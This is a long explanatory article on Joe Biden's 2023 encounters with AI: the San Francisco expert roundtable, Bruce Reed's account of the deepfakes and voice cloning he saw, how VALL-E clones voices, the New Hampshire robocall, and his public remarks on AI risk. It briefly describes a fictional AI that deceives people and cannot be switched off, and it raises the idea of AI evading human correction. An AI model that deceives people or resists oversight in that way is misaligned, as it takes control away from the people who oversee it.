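The other five were mostly academics. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where Rob Reich was an associate director. Oren Etzioni had been chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a research organization. Jennifer Doudna, a chemist at Berkeley, had shared a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing. Sal Khan had founded Khan Academy, which offers free lessons online, and had recently launched a tutoring chatbot called Khanmigo.

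A White House official quoted by MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, said the guest list included people who had spoken out about jobs, children and bias, and others who understood AI's benefits for education and medicine. Khan and Doudna were presumably in the second group.

Diamond reported for CNN that Biden wanted a "non-industry perspective". Nobody at the table ran a large AI company, unlike the four people he had dropped in on in May, but several guests had ties to the industry. Li had led AI work at Google Cloud and sat on Twitter's board. She was also a scientific partner at Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in AI startups and published her account of the meeting as *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden's AI Meeting*. Etzioni became technical director of an incubator for AI companies. In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI gave Khan an early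 look at the model that became GPT-4, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sal Khan on AI + Education* (2025).

### Four minutes in public

*Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023) records that reporters entered the room at 1:12 and left at 1:17. Biden spent most of those five minutes on his record. He said AI was already helping people search the internet and avoid traffic, and he promised to protect privacy, address bias and disinformation, and make sure AI systems were safe before their release. He said social media had shown what powerful technology could do without safeguards.

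The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'* reported that Biden also warned about job losses. The official transcript contains no such warning, only a reference to risks "to our economy". After he spoke, reporters shouted questions about his son Hunter, whose guilty plea was the bigger story that day. Biden replied, "I'm very proud of my son," before the press left.

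The meeting probably ran over. Biden was scheduled to start at 1:00 and take off by helicopter at 2:30. The drive to the helicopter took 13 minutes, so he would have had to leave the hotel by about 2:15. He started 13 minutes late, and his motorcade didn't leave until 2:50. Even allowing for the late start, he seems to have stayed at least 20 minutes longer than planned. That is slightly better evidence of his interest than a guest's compliment, although presidents often run late and he may have used some of the time for something else.

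### What the guests told him

Etzioni gave the fullest account at a policy conference in Aspen later that year. In the transcript, the Technology Policy Institute's *AI* (2023), he said the session lasted about 90 minutes, which fits when the motorcade left. He had three minutes to make his case. If the others had the same, the pitches took less than half an hour in total and left about an hour for questions and discussion.

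Etzioni first asked Biden to support AI for people with disabilities. He reasoned that AI helps people most with whatever they find hardest, so someone who has trouble seeing or walking stands to gain more than someone who doesn't. Biden didn't take up the idea. According to Etzioni, who described the meeting to an audience in Aspen, Biden indicated that he would want a broader consensus than one guest's opinion. Etzioni was ready for this and proposed letting more AI students and skilled workers from abroad stay in the country, which would cost no money.

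Etzioni came away with nothing definite, which makes his description of Biden as "focused, engaged, sharp, even witty" easier to believe. As an example of Biden's wit, he recalled someone telling the president that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, agreed with a very conservative senator about banning facial recognition. "Help me, Father," Biden said, and asked whether that was possible.

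Competition with China also came up, and Etzioni said it was "top of mind". He remembered that people from the National Security Council and the "chief of staff" were in the room. *Pool Reports of June 19, 2023* (Earle and Gangitano, 2023) doesn't list Zients, the chief of staff, among the passengers on Biden's flight to California, but it does list his deputy, Reed, and Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser. Etzioni may have had Reed and Neuberger in mind.

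Li and Reich wanted money for public research. In a joint statement for Stanford HAI (2023), they said they had told Biden that this was "America's moonshot moment" and that the government should invest in AI as it had in NASA. They argued that training an advanced model takes enormous computing power, which large companies can afford and universities mostly can't. According to their figures, 65 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry and fewer than 1 percent into government, partly because industry offered computing power as well as higher salaries.

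They also wrote that industry had produced 32 significant AI breakthroughs in 2022 and universities only three. Li's own account gives the same numbers but more modestly describes the breakthroughs as machine learning models. A count of large models favors whoever can pay to train them, and a university may contribute a good idea without training one.

Their remedy was the National AI Research Resource, a proposed public pool of computing power for researchers. Li was lobbying Biden for a plan she had helped develop as a member of its federal task force in 2021 and 2022. Prabhakar would probably have been easy to persuade, since she had called for shared computing power and data in her speech that March.

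The word "moonshot" suited Biden, who had led the Cancer Moonshot as vice president. In GeekWire's *What this veteran AI leader discussed with President Biden*, Etzioni said the president was passionate about a bold move against diseases such as cancer and thought AI had a tremendous role to play in biology. But the guests didn't all mean the same thing by the word. Steyer told the Los Angeles Times that a couple of people had called this a moonshot moment, then said that a "small handful of large companies" must not be allowed to drive the future of AI. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in a headline, which the White House included in its press digest, that California leaders were asking for a moonshot "to regulate AI". Li and Reich wanted careful regulation, particularly of deepfakes, but they also warned that stifling innovation could lead to deaths.

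Steyer said he had also told Biden that young people could be the biggest winners or losers from AI, and that it could make their mental health problems worse.

Harris focused on "truth, trust and democracy". He told NPR two days later, in KALW's *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*, that AI would "supercharge" the misinformation already on social media. He mentioned a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft and a fake picture of a bombed Pentagon. Etzioni was similarly worried about elections, and told GeekWire that a flood of false stories shortly before a close vote could change the result before anyone could stop them.

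According to Harris, the group discussed issues and didn't focus on specific regulatory proposals. The requests from Etzioni and the Stanford professors were for money and visas, not for rules that AI companies would have to follow. Harris said he was discussing such rules with OSTP and others in the administration, and gave liability as an example. If a company had to pay for the harm people did with its model, it would have a reason to slow down before releasing it.

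### Facial recognition, and a disagreement about schools

Buolamwini came away hopeful. She said in Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism* that the conversation had started with AI's effects on real people, not just its abilities. She had in mind people like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. They arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters, and she said he spent 30 hours in custody. According to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*, she raised the use of facial recognition and other biometric systems in education and health care as well as policing.

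Better training data might have prevented that arrest, but she also objected that a system that recognized every face correctly would let the government follow anyone through a public place. She therefore wanted the Transportation Security Administration to halt its trial of face scans at 25 airports. She also wanted the Biden administration to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding on federal agencies and then push Congress to pass it as law. She made these demands publicly two days after the meeting and didn't say whether she had raised each of them with Biden.

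She was bothered by someone's excitement about using AI in education, and objected that the systems in question relied on models whose makers wouldn't disclose their training data. She said some of the workers who labeled toxic material for such models earned one or two dollars an hour. She didn't name anyone, but Khan was the guest with a classroom chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. He discussed the meeting with a local television station that evening, according to NBC Bay Area's *A closer look* (2023).

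Buolamwini's complaint was about how companies had built the models, not whether they helped children learn. Khan later became more cautious about the learning benefits. Three years after Khanmigo's launch, he wrote in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the first version hadn't changed student learning as much as many had hoped. He rejected the conclusion that AI tutoring had failed and said the experience had taught the company what to improve.

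### Who was missing

The guests included people who had worked for years on bias, children, disinformation and public research, but no one who had worked for years on jobs. There was no union leader or labor economist on the list, although Hollywood writers were on strike at the time and wanted limits on AI in their contracts. Etzioni told GeekWire that job losses could come much faster than people expected and that the government should pay for training, but he didn't say that he had raised this with Biden.

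The scientists most famous for warning that AI could cause human extinction were also missing from the meeting at the Fairmont. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google that spring to speak more freely about AI's risks, was not there. Neither was OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had joined scientists and others in May in signing a one-sentence statement about the "risk of extinction".

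Harris came closest to representing that view. In a talk in March, he had said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. When NPR asked whether he belonged to that half, he didn't answer directly. He said that he didn't want to alarm people but that the stakes were "incredibly high", and that some people he knew at AI companies didn't know how to safely manage even existing systems. But he said he had focused on democracy in the meeting with Biden. He didn't explain why, though he may have thought fake videos would be more persuasive to a president facing an election.

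At least three guests would probably have argued with Biden if he had brought up the risk of extinction from AI. At Aspen, Etzioni described AI as a powerful tool with "very, very limited autonomy", a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, and said that a six-month pause in training advanced systems would accomplish nothing. Li didn't share the fear of extinction and wanted to focus on present problems, according to People of Color in Tech's *Fei-Fei Li Is The AI Pioneer Urging "Moonshot" Funding* (2023). Buolamwini supported a ban on killer robots, but when people asked her about computers rising up against humanity, she preferred to talk about how AI "can kill us slowly", such as by denying someone a kidney transplant.

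Biden's warning about loss of control did not come from this meeting, because he had given it 19 days earlier. In his 1 June speech to Air Force cadets, he said that some of the eight scientists he had met feared AI could "overtake human thinking and planning" (Musto, 2023, *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking*). The Fairmont meeting also had eight guests, but he was referring to an earlier meeting.

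### The fundraisers

Biden was also in California to raise money for his 2024 campaign. Fundraising was a "significant portion" of the trip, according to an Associated Press story that FOX 11 Los Angeles ran as *President Biden talks AI with tech leaders in San Francisco*. He attended two fundraisers the day before the AI meeting and two more on the evening of the meeting.

The first fundraiser was at the home of Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Shannon Hunt-Scott. Scott was also the company's executive vice president for AI, as Engadget's *President Biden meets with AI tech leaders in San Francisco* noted. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, Microsoft board member and early investor in OpenAI, co-hosted. Bose and Hunnicutt, who saw the invitation before the trip, reported for Reuters that an individual could give up to $929,600 to the joint fund of Biden's campaign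 and the Democratic Party.

About 40 guests listened to Biden on the Scotts' deck. In the remarks that Earle and Gangitano recorded, he talked about democracy, guns, abortion and foreign policy, but not AI. He then went to Steve Westly's home in Atherton. Westly introduced him as the most powerful person in the world, and Biden made the sign of the cross, which drew laughter. That gesture makes Etzioni's story about "Help me, Father" seem more plausible. Hours after the AI meeting, Biden spoke to about 130 people at a house in Kentfield, where Newsom spoke first, and then to a group of climate donors at a San Francisco restaurant.

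The Los Angeles Times wrote that Biden was "engaging both sides", seeking money from wealthy donors while his administration examined the risks of their technology. In its headline, the Washington Examiner described him as tacking the AI meeting on to a California tour. Neither newspaper suggested that a donor had influenced his policy.

There were still reasons for suspicion. Bose and Hunnicutt noted that technology companies had sought closer ties with Biden during the 2020 campaign to have a voice as governments investigated them. De Vynck and Lima reported that some critics already thought AI companies were trying to shape regulation to suit themselves. Reporters covering the Los Gatos fundraiser had to leave after Biden's speech, so they couldn't hear any conversation he might have had with Scott or Hoffman.

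The fundraisers gave people with AI interests a chance to lobby Biden, but there is no evidence that they used it. Microsoft could also reach him without a fundraiser, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met him at the White House in May. The day after the Scotts' party, Biden spent about an hour and a half with a group that included some of the industry's loudest critics. He brought Prabhakar, Reed and Neuberger across the country with him, which suggests that the White House took the AI meeting seriously.

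### After the meeting

Most of what followed the meeting was already under way. Biden announced in his opening remarks that Vice President Harris would meet civil rights and consumer groups in July, so his guests can't have prompted that plan. White House officials told MeriTalk the same day that they were seeking commitments from AI companies, and Diamond reported that they were preparing executive orders.

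When seven companies made the voluntary commitments a month later, Etzioni called them "lovely, lovely principles" and asked, "Can we get to work now?" He liked the promises on transparency and testing before release. But he wanted the government to leave research fairly free and regulate what companies put on the market. He also wanted it to settle who was liable if a chatbot gave someone instructions for a biological weapon.

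Li and Reich published their appeal for public investment on 30 June. On 31 October, the day after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Li took part in a Stanford seminar where speakers welcomed new computing power and data for universities, according to Stanford News' *Legislation bolsters public AI research efforts* (2023). Her three minutes or so with Biden probably made little difference to the plan for a national research resource, which was older than the Fairmont meeting and had support inside the White House.

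Buolamwini got part of what she wanted from Biden's executive order. She called it "quite comprehensive" in Marketplace's *Biden's executive order aims to limit the harms of AI*, but said much would depend on how agencies carried it out. She was more critical in Syed's interview, *'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023). She was glad that the order built on the Blueprint's protection from algorithmic discrimination, but noted that it mostly affected federal agencies and federally funded work. She still wanted legislation and a way for people already harmed by AI to get redress. In February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order, she spoke at Duke University about the need to "institutionalize protections", according to the Duke Chronicle's *AI researcher Joy Buolamwini discusses bias in facial recognition technologies* (2025).

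## Deepfakes, voice cloning and a film: what reportedly alarmed him

Some of the best-known stories about Biden and AI come from an Associated Press report published on the morning of 30 October 2023, hours before he signed the executive order. According to the report, he saw fake pictures of himself and his dog, heard software copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech, and spent time at Camp David, the president's retreat in Maryland, watching a Tom Cruise film about a murderous AI. Most of these stories rely on the account of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff.

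### Reed's interview

In Boak and O'Brien's report in Fortune, Reed said that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images "of himself, of his dog" and learned that AI wrote bad poetry. He had also "seen and heard" voice cloning. Reed called it "incredible and terrifying" and said it could take "three seconds of your voice and turn it into an entire fake conversation".

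Reed gave no dates and didn't say who had shown Biden any of this. His claim about the dog picture is fairly well supported, because Prabhakar later described a picture of Commander at the Resolute desk. Reed is the only source for the fake images of Biden. His claim about the fake voice has the best support, since Biden said at the signing that he had watched a fake of himself. But Biden and Reed both used the figure of three seconds that day, so they may well have got it from the same briefing or the same draft of the speech.

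Reed was in a good position to know what worried Biden. In the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025), part of an inquiry into Biden's alleged decline in office, he said he had been Biden's chief of staff for almost three years during the Obama administration. During the 2020 campaign he sat next to Biden in a van that sometimes covered 400 or 500 miles a day. He was also a skilled writer who had an English degree, started in politics as a speechwriter for Al Gore, and turned down a speechwriting job with Biden in 1987. By August 2025 he was head of AI at Common Sense Media, the children's group run by Jim Steyer, one of the guests at the Fairmont.

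### How software copies a voice from three seconds

The three-second figure probably goes back to a paper that Microsoft researchers published in January 2023, although neither Reed nor Biden named a source. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced VALL-E, a system that could imitate a stranger's voice from a 3-second recording. Some systems had worked with samples that short in 2018, but they did much better with speakers like those in their training data than with new ones.

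Ordinary text-to-speech software already sounded good by then, but its makers usually needed dozens of hours of clean studio recordings from one person, or hundreds of hours from several people, to train it. VALL-E avoided the need for such recordings by treating speech much as ChatGPT treats text.

VALL-E first compresses the recording. Digital audio is a long list of numbers, 24,000 per second at the quality VALL-E uses, and predicting them one by one would take far too much computing. VALL-E therefore uses EnCodec, an existing program that shrinks audio for sending over a network. EnCodec divides each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code describes what the earlier ones missed. Three seconds of speech becomes 225 slices, or 1,800 codes.

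Next comes training. Wang and colleagues used 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. Speech recognition software produced the transcripts, which they converted into phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words. From these the model learned to predict each code from the phonemes and the codes that came before it. Call the phonemes x, the codes from the voice sample s, and the first code of each new slice c₁, c₂ and so on. The model then works out the probability of a whole stretch of speech by multiplying:

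P(c₁, …, cₙ | x, s) = P(c₁ | x, s) × P(c₂ | c₁, x, s) × … × P(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁, x, s)

Each factor is the probability of one code, given everything before it. A second model fills in the other seven codes for all the slices, one layer at a time.

VALL-E can clone a new person's voice without being retrained. The user supplies the short recording, its transcript and a new sentence. The model treats the recording as the start of a longer utterance and continues it. In the training data, a person who began a sentence usually finished it, so the most likely continuation is in the same voice. EnCodec's decoder then turns the new codes into sound.

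Besides the voice, the cloned speech tends to reproduce the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room, such as anger or an echo in the sample. In one of the paper's tests, listeners rated the cloned speech 0.04 points more natural than real recordings, which is effectively a tie.

An "entire fake conversation" takes more than a cloned voice. VALL-E only reads text aloud, so a person or a chatbot has to supply the replies, and quickly if the call is live. The researchers suggested combining VALL-E with a language model such as GPT-3, but three seconds of a man's speech still wouldn't provide personal details such as what he calls his grandmother.

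The technology improved quickly after Reed's interview, and in 2026 a familiar voice on the phone is poor evidence of who is calling. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reported that a new version had reached human parity, still from a 3-second sample. One of its two main changes addressed repetition in the model's output, and the other grouped the audio codes so that the model had fewer steps to predict. By February 2025, predicting audio codes was a typical way to build such systems, according to *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025), and they could already produce high-quality speech in an unfamiliar person's voice. That paper introduced a more precise way to train out the remaining faults.

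### The fake draft announcement

Presidents are recorded clearly for many hours, so anyone who wanted to fake Biden had far more than three seconds of audio to work with. Reports don't identify which fakes he saw, but one of the best known at the time showed him announcing a military draft.

The Post Millennial, a conservative Canadian publication, posted the fake video of Biden on 27 February 2023. According to 10TV, the conservative group Turning Point USA made it from a real White House video from December 2021. The fake Biden blamed the war in Ukraine and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and said that men and women turning 20 that year would be the first to enter a draft lottery. The commentator Jack Posobiec then explained that AI had made the clip from a script by the show's producers, and called it a "pre-creation" of what could happen.

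The Daily Dot's *‘Legitimate use of deepfakes’* (2023) reported that week that experts disagreed about whether this was a dangerous misuse of AI or a responsible use. The caption and Posobiec's explanation made the original hard to mistake for news, at least for people who watched to the end.

Then other people cut the explanation out. Tuquero (2023), in *Biden did not announce a military draft. This video is AI-generated*, traced a version that appeared on Facebook on 15 October, a week into the war between Israel and Hamas and two weeks before Biden signed the order. It went straight from the fake Biden to a man who angrily refused to let his children fight. Most people don't know offhand that a draft needs the approval of Congress and that existing law only covers the registration of men, but a viewer who did might have been suspicious.

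Someone later edited the clip to add a reference to a ground operation in Iran, which took less work than making a new fake. EBU Spotlight's *Video showing Biden ‘announcing’ compulsory military service is AI-generated* pointed out an obvious cut nine seconds in, where the voice changes tone.

Tristan Harris mentioned the draft video to NPR after the San Francisco meeting, but that doesn't show that he described it to Biden or that Biden had seen it.

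### The New Hampshire robocall

The most consequential fake of Biden's voice came 12 weeks after he signed the order, so it can't have been one of his reasons. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters got a recorded phone call in which he seemed to tell them to stay home and save their vote for November.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, reconstructed what he did from emails, payment records and an interview. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The acquaintance, a street magician, used software from the company ElevenLabs and sent back two versions of the recording by 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work. By 7:12 the next evening, a calling company had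 placed 9,581 calls, so the fake voice cost less than two cents a call.

Besides using an imitation of Biden's voice, Kramer put "malarkey" in the script because he considered it Biden's signature word. He also made the calls appear to come from a number belonging to the household of a former state Democratic chair, who was running a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer told investigators that people in New Hampshire were more likely to answer a call from someone in the state.

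The FCC fined him $6 million for the false number, under a law against misleading caller identification that applies regardless of what is in the recording. In February 2024, the agency had confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also cover AI-generated voices.

### Scams on older people

Boak and O'Brien wrote that Biden also wanted to protect older Americans from calls in which AI imitated a relative's voice to get money. They didn't put this in quotation marks or attribute it to Reed, though he or another aide presumably told them. They also didn't explain why Biden focused on older people. When Biden described the same fraud at the signing, he spoke only of "loved ones".

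The three seconds matter because a criminal who wants to sound like someone's grandson probably won't find hours of clean recordings, but may well find a short clip on social media or a voicemail greeting. The call works because the victim trusts the person being imitated. The FCC considered cloned voices a particular danger for the same reason, since they can persuade people that a family member needs them to do something. A grandmother who thinks her grandson is in jail may not listen for flaws in the audio, and a phone line would hide some of them.

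Biden was 80 when the report came out, and had grandchildren. He could picture himself receiving such a call, and he had already heard what the software could do with a voice. The danger was also easy to explain to voters, because they already knew about phone fraud and Biden could describe the new version without explaining how AI worked.

Boak and O'Brien also connected the anecdotes about fakes to policy more directly than the others. They wrote that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labeling and watermarking AI-made content, but they made no such claim about the film.

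### A film at Camp David

*Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the first few minutes. Biden watched the film with Reed one weekend at Camp David.

Reed said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before the film, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed took for granted that Biden was already concerned, and his comment about what was on the screen sounds like a joke. He didn't quote anything Biden said about the film, and he didn't mention the executive order in that sentence. Boak and O'Brien used the story as an example of how "seemingly inescapable" AI had become for Biden, even while he was relaxing.

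Other writers made much more of it. Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023), in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, said that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* makes the boldest claim in its headline, though the article concedes that the film wasn't the only thing that persuaded him. The Blaze wrote that the film had made him "even more determined to issue the order", and the columnist Taylor Millard suggested that this might be the only executive order "ever inspired by Tom Cruise". According to *Biden Got Freaked Out About AI and National Security* (2023), the film "particularly alarmed" him, but Reed had used his strongest word, "terrifying", for voice cloning.

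Some retellings were more restrained. GameSpot said only that *Mission Impossible* had increased Biden's worries, which is close to what Reed said. The Independent described Biden's alarm at the fakes as part of the official meetings and treated the film separately.

All these writers quoted the same sentence from the same interview, and none of them found another witness. The number of articles therefore adds nothing to the evidence, though a reader who saw three or four of the headlines could easily have thought it did. GameSpot and The A.V. Club also mistakenly called Reed the chief of staff.

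### When he watched it

Later in their article, Hagy and Jones noted that it was unclear when Biden had seen the film, and that the order had been months in the making. He most likely saw it over the weekend of 14 to 16 July. Puzzanghera's *Pool Reports of July 14, 2023* (2023) lists Reed among the four aides on Biden's helicopter to Camp David that Friday, two days after the film opened. According to Petrizzo's *Pool Reports of July 16, 2023* (2023), Reed flew back with him on Sunday evening. Neither reporter mentions a film, but reporters wouldn't normally know what a president watched at Camp David.

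Biden's official schedule, in the White House's *Administration of Joseph R. Biden, Jr., 2023* (2023), shows no other weekend at Camp David between then and the middle of September, though he spent the night of Thursday 17 August there before a summit with the leaders of Japan and South Korea. A weekend later in the fall is also possible.

Another small clue comes from a podcast interview recorded on 27 July, in which Biden was asked which television show gave the most accurate picture of Washington. "Mission Impossible," he joked, according to The Hill's *Biden sees ‘Oppenheimer’ night Trump gets indicted on Jan. 6 charges* (2023). That answer would be natural for someone who had seen the film 12 days earlier, but also for anyone his age, since the original series began in the 1960s.

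Even if Biden saw the film on the earliest possible date, it could not have started the policy, because his staff were already working on the companies' voluntary commitments and on executive orders when it opened. The commitments came five days after the July weekend ended, which is hardly enough time to negotiate them from scratch. If Biden watched the film in the fall, it could have influenced even less of the order.

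The film could still have made him more impatient, or given him an example to use with his staff. Evidence of that would be an aide remembering that he brought up the Entity in a meeting or asked for a change to the order afterwards, but Reed described neither. On 1 August Biden also went to see *Oppenheimer*, about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. That film is arguably more relevant to a president worried about a dangerous technology, but Reed didn't mention it.

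### Fake voices and rogue machines

The film's AI, the Entity, relies heavily on deception. It sinks the submarine by tricking the crew with an enemy that isn't there, manipulates digital information to gain power over governments and, as The A.V. Club noticed, fakes the voice of Benji, one of the heroes. It also acts against its makers, and nobody can simply switch it off. The film story tends to be counted as evidence that Biden feared losing control of AI. Reed didn't specify what worried Biden, but if he did come away with "plenty more to worry about", he may have been thinking of the fake voice as much as the loss of control.

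Aides showed Biden AI fakes, he heard a cloned voice, and his own family were among the people who might fall for one. The software already worked, so he could see the problem without predicting future technology. The evidence that this worried him is fairly good by the standards of private conversations, since it includes his own account as well as Reed's.

In 2023 there was no real case of an AI escaping human control, so Biden could only hear about the possibility from people who worked on the technology or watch a fictional version. His warning to the Air Force cadets is better evidence that he took the possibility seriously. He gave it almost six weeks before the film opened, so he didn't get the idea from the film.

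## What Biden said in public about the dangers of AI

Biden's public comments on the dangers of AI became longer and more specific during 2023. In April he told a reporter that AI "could be" dangerous. By the end of October he was warning about hackers, biological weapons, phone fraud and biased software in a single speech. Of his main statements on AI that year, only the one to Air Force cadets on 1 June clearly raised the idea that machines might outdo human thought. That remark is hard to link to any of his known meetings.

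### April and May

At the end of the public part of the PCAST meeting on 4 April, a reporter asked twice whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," Biden said. "It could be." He had sounded surer a few minutes earlier, when he named privacy, bias and disinformation as problems to address, but those remarks were probably written for him. His answer to the reporter was his own, and he had probably only just seen ChatGPT at work when he gave it.

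A month later he was more emphatic. On 4 May he told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". According to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*, he added, "I know you understand that," and said he hoped they could "educate us" about what was most needed to protect society. Biden's own words were polite, though "scolds" may suit other parts of the meeting. He assumed the executives knew the danger and asked them what to do about it, although their companies had a stake in the answer.

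Biden didn't say what the danger was. The White House readout mentions risks to individuals, society and national security, but it attributes them to Biden and Harris jointly and doesn't quote him.

On 10 May, six days after he saw the company chiefs, Biden told Democratic donors that climate was "the only existential threat any of us face", so he did not count AI as one (*Remarks at a Democratic National Committee Reception in New York City*, 2023).

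### The Air Force Academy remark

Three weeks later, Biden said in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023, official transcript) that new technologies, from AI to 3D printing, could "change the character of conflict itself". He said he had met in the Oval Office with "8 leading scientists" in AI, and that some of them were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He called this "an incredible opportunity, but a lot to deal with" and moved on to the B-21 bomber.

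"Overtake" could mean that AI will plan better than people or that people will lose control of it. The first can happen without the second, as it has with chess programs. But people who fear losing control of AI often start from the first, because a system that generally plans better than people might also get around their attempts to correct it. The remark is therefore the closest Biden came in 2023 to describing loss-of-control risk. He presented it as the worry of some scientists and didn't say whether he shared it.

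None of his known AI meetings before that day fits the description:

- The PCAST meeting on 4 April was full of scientists, but it took place in the State Dining Room and the council had 28 members.
- The ChatGPT demonstration took place in the Oval Office, but the only people known to have attended were Biden and his aides.
- The 4 May meeting was in the Roosevelt Room. The pool report in the American Presidency Project lists four company chiefs and a group of officials.

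The San Francisco meeting with eight outside experts came after the speech.

Biden's later remarks don't settle the matter. When he went over his earlier AI meetings in San Francisco, he mentioned the company chiefs, his science council and "some of America's top minds", but no session in the Oval Office, according to the transcript, *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (2023). The "top minds" could be the missing eight. But that September he also described the science council, PCAST, as "some of the top minds in America", so he may have meant the council.

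According to the White House transcript, Biden recalled in September that he had met 10 or 12 major AI figures. He may have been counting the four company chiefs and the eight San Francisco guests, who would make 12, so there need not have been another meeting.

Biden could be careless about such details. On 21 July, when seven companies made voluntary commitments, he said that he and Harris had met "these leaders" two months before and that most of them were "here again". All four companies from the May meeting had sent someone, but of the executives he referred to, as listed by the Office of the Federal Register, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also been there in May.

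The numbers in his stories also changed. He liked to quote a professor who compared a turning point in history to a driver suddenly turning the wheel. At the Academy, the driver turned it 10 degrees. In *Remarks by President Biden at a Campaign Reception* (2023), the transcript of a Maine fundraiser that July, the turn had become 30 or 45 degrees.

The PCAST meeting and the Oval Office demonstration probably happened within days of each other, so Biden may have merged them. But he stopped to correct 12 to eight, which suggests he had a particular group in mind, and presidents hold many meetings that nobody announces. An unannounced meeting seems slightly more likely, but confirming it would require a visitor log or an account from one of the scientists.

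Biden could have picked up the worry without any meeting. Fox News noted in its report on the speech that industry leaders and scientists had recently signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. AI's dangers also came up at the last White House briefing before the ceremony, where National Security Council spokesman John Kirby said the government took the issue "extremely seriously".

### From July to the signing

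In his speech on the voluntary commitments, Biden listed risks to society, the economy and national security, as he had in April and June (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). This time he also said that AI could "disrupt jobs and industries". He warned that new technologies "don't have to, but can" threaten democracy.

In his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), on 19 September, Biden spoke of AI's "enormous potential and enormous peril", a phrase that differed by one word from what he had told the company chiefs. He also said that AI technologies should not become "weapons of oppression", a danger he hadn't raised in his earlier speeches on AI. He wanted people to govern the technology, "not the other way around, having it govern us".

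By that last phrase, Biden probably meant that governments shouldn't leave the technology to run its own course, since it came at the end of a sentence about strengthening rules and making AI safe before its release. Taken literally, though, it describes a loss of control. Other leaders were more direct, and *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a collection of what countries said about the subject that week, includes some speeches specifically about existential risk. It describes Israel and the United Kingdom as favoring serious global action and Malta as completely dismissive. In his speech, Biden used the words "existential threat" about climate change rather than AI, as he had at the Academy.

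Eight days later he met PCAST again and said that AI presented a "profound risk if we don't do it well", adding that "we can't kid ourselves". He didn't say what the risk was. He welcomed the tentative deal to end the Hollywood writers' strike, which included assurances about the use of AI. He also said he would "hate like hell" for people three generations from now to look back and see that his generation had powerful scientific tools and messed it up, though this was a fear of wasting science rather than of being harmed by it.

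The signing speech on 30 October was far more detailed. Biden said that AI could help hackers break into the software that society runs on, and that he wanted to make sure it posed no chemical, biological or nuclear risks. He talked about deepfakes that ruin reputations, and about biased tools that help decide who gets a home, a benefit or a job. He worried about employers using AI to "shortchange workers".

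He didn't mention systems escaping human control, though his script may have hinted at it. He said that "we need to govern this technology, not—and there's no other way around it", and the break after "not" suggests that the script repeated the line from the United Nations and he lost his place. Near the end he also spoke of rights from "our Creator" that "no creation can take away". This sounds like a speechwriter thinking about AI, but it's too vague to count as a warning.

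The table includes a danger only if Biden mentioned it himself, except where noted.

| Date and audience | Privacy and bias | Disinformation | Jobs | National security | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April, PCAST | Yes | Yes | Only "our economy" | Yes | No |
| 4 May, company chiefs | No | No | No | Only in the readout | No |
| 1 June, Air Force cadets | No | No | No | Yes, in war | Some scientists' worry |
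| 20 June, San Francisco experts | Yes | Yes | Only "our economy" | Yes | No |
| 21 July, voluntary commitments | Yes | Only through labeling | Yes | Yes | No |
| 19 September, United Nations | No | No | No | No | Possibly, in "govern us" |
| 27 September, PCAST | No | Only through watermarking | Only the writers' deal | No | No |
| 30 October, signing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A "yes" can mean only a brief mention. In April and June, for example, Biden included national security in a list of three items but didn't explain how AI might harm it. He mentioned weapons of mass destruction and phone fraud only in October.

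### The comparison with social media

On 4 April Biden said that social media had shown the harm that "powerful technologies can do without the right safeguards in place". He said almost the same thing on 20 June and 21 July. In April he added that social media had hurt people's mental health and self-image and caused feelings of hopelessness, "especially among young people".

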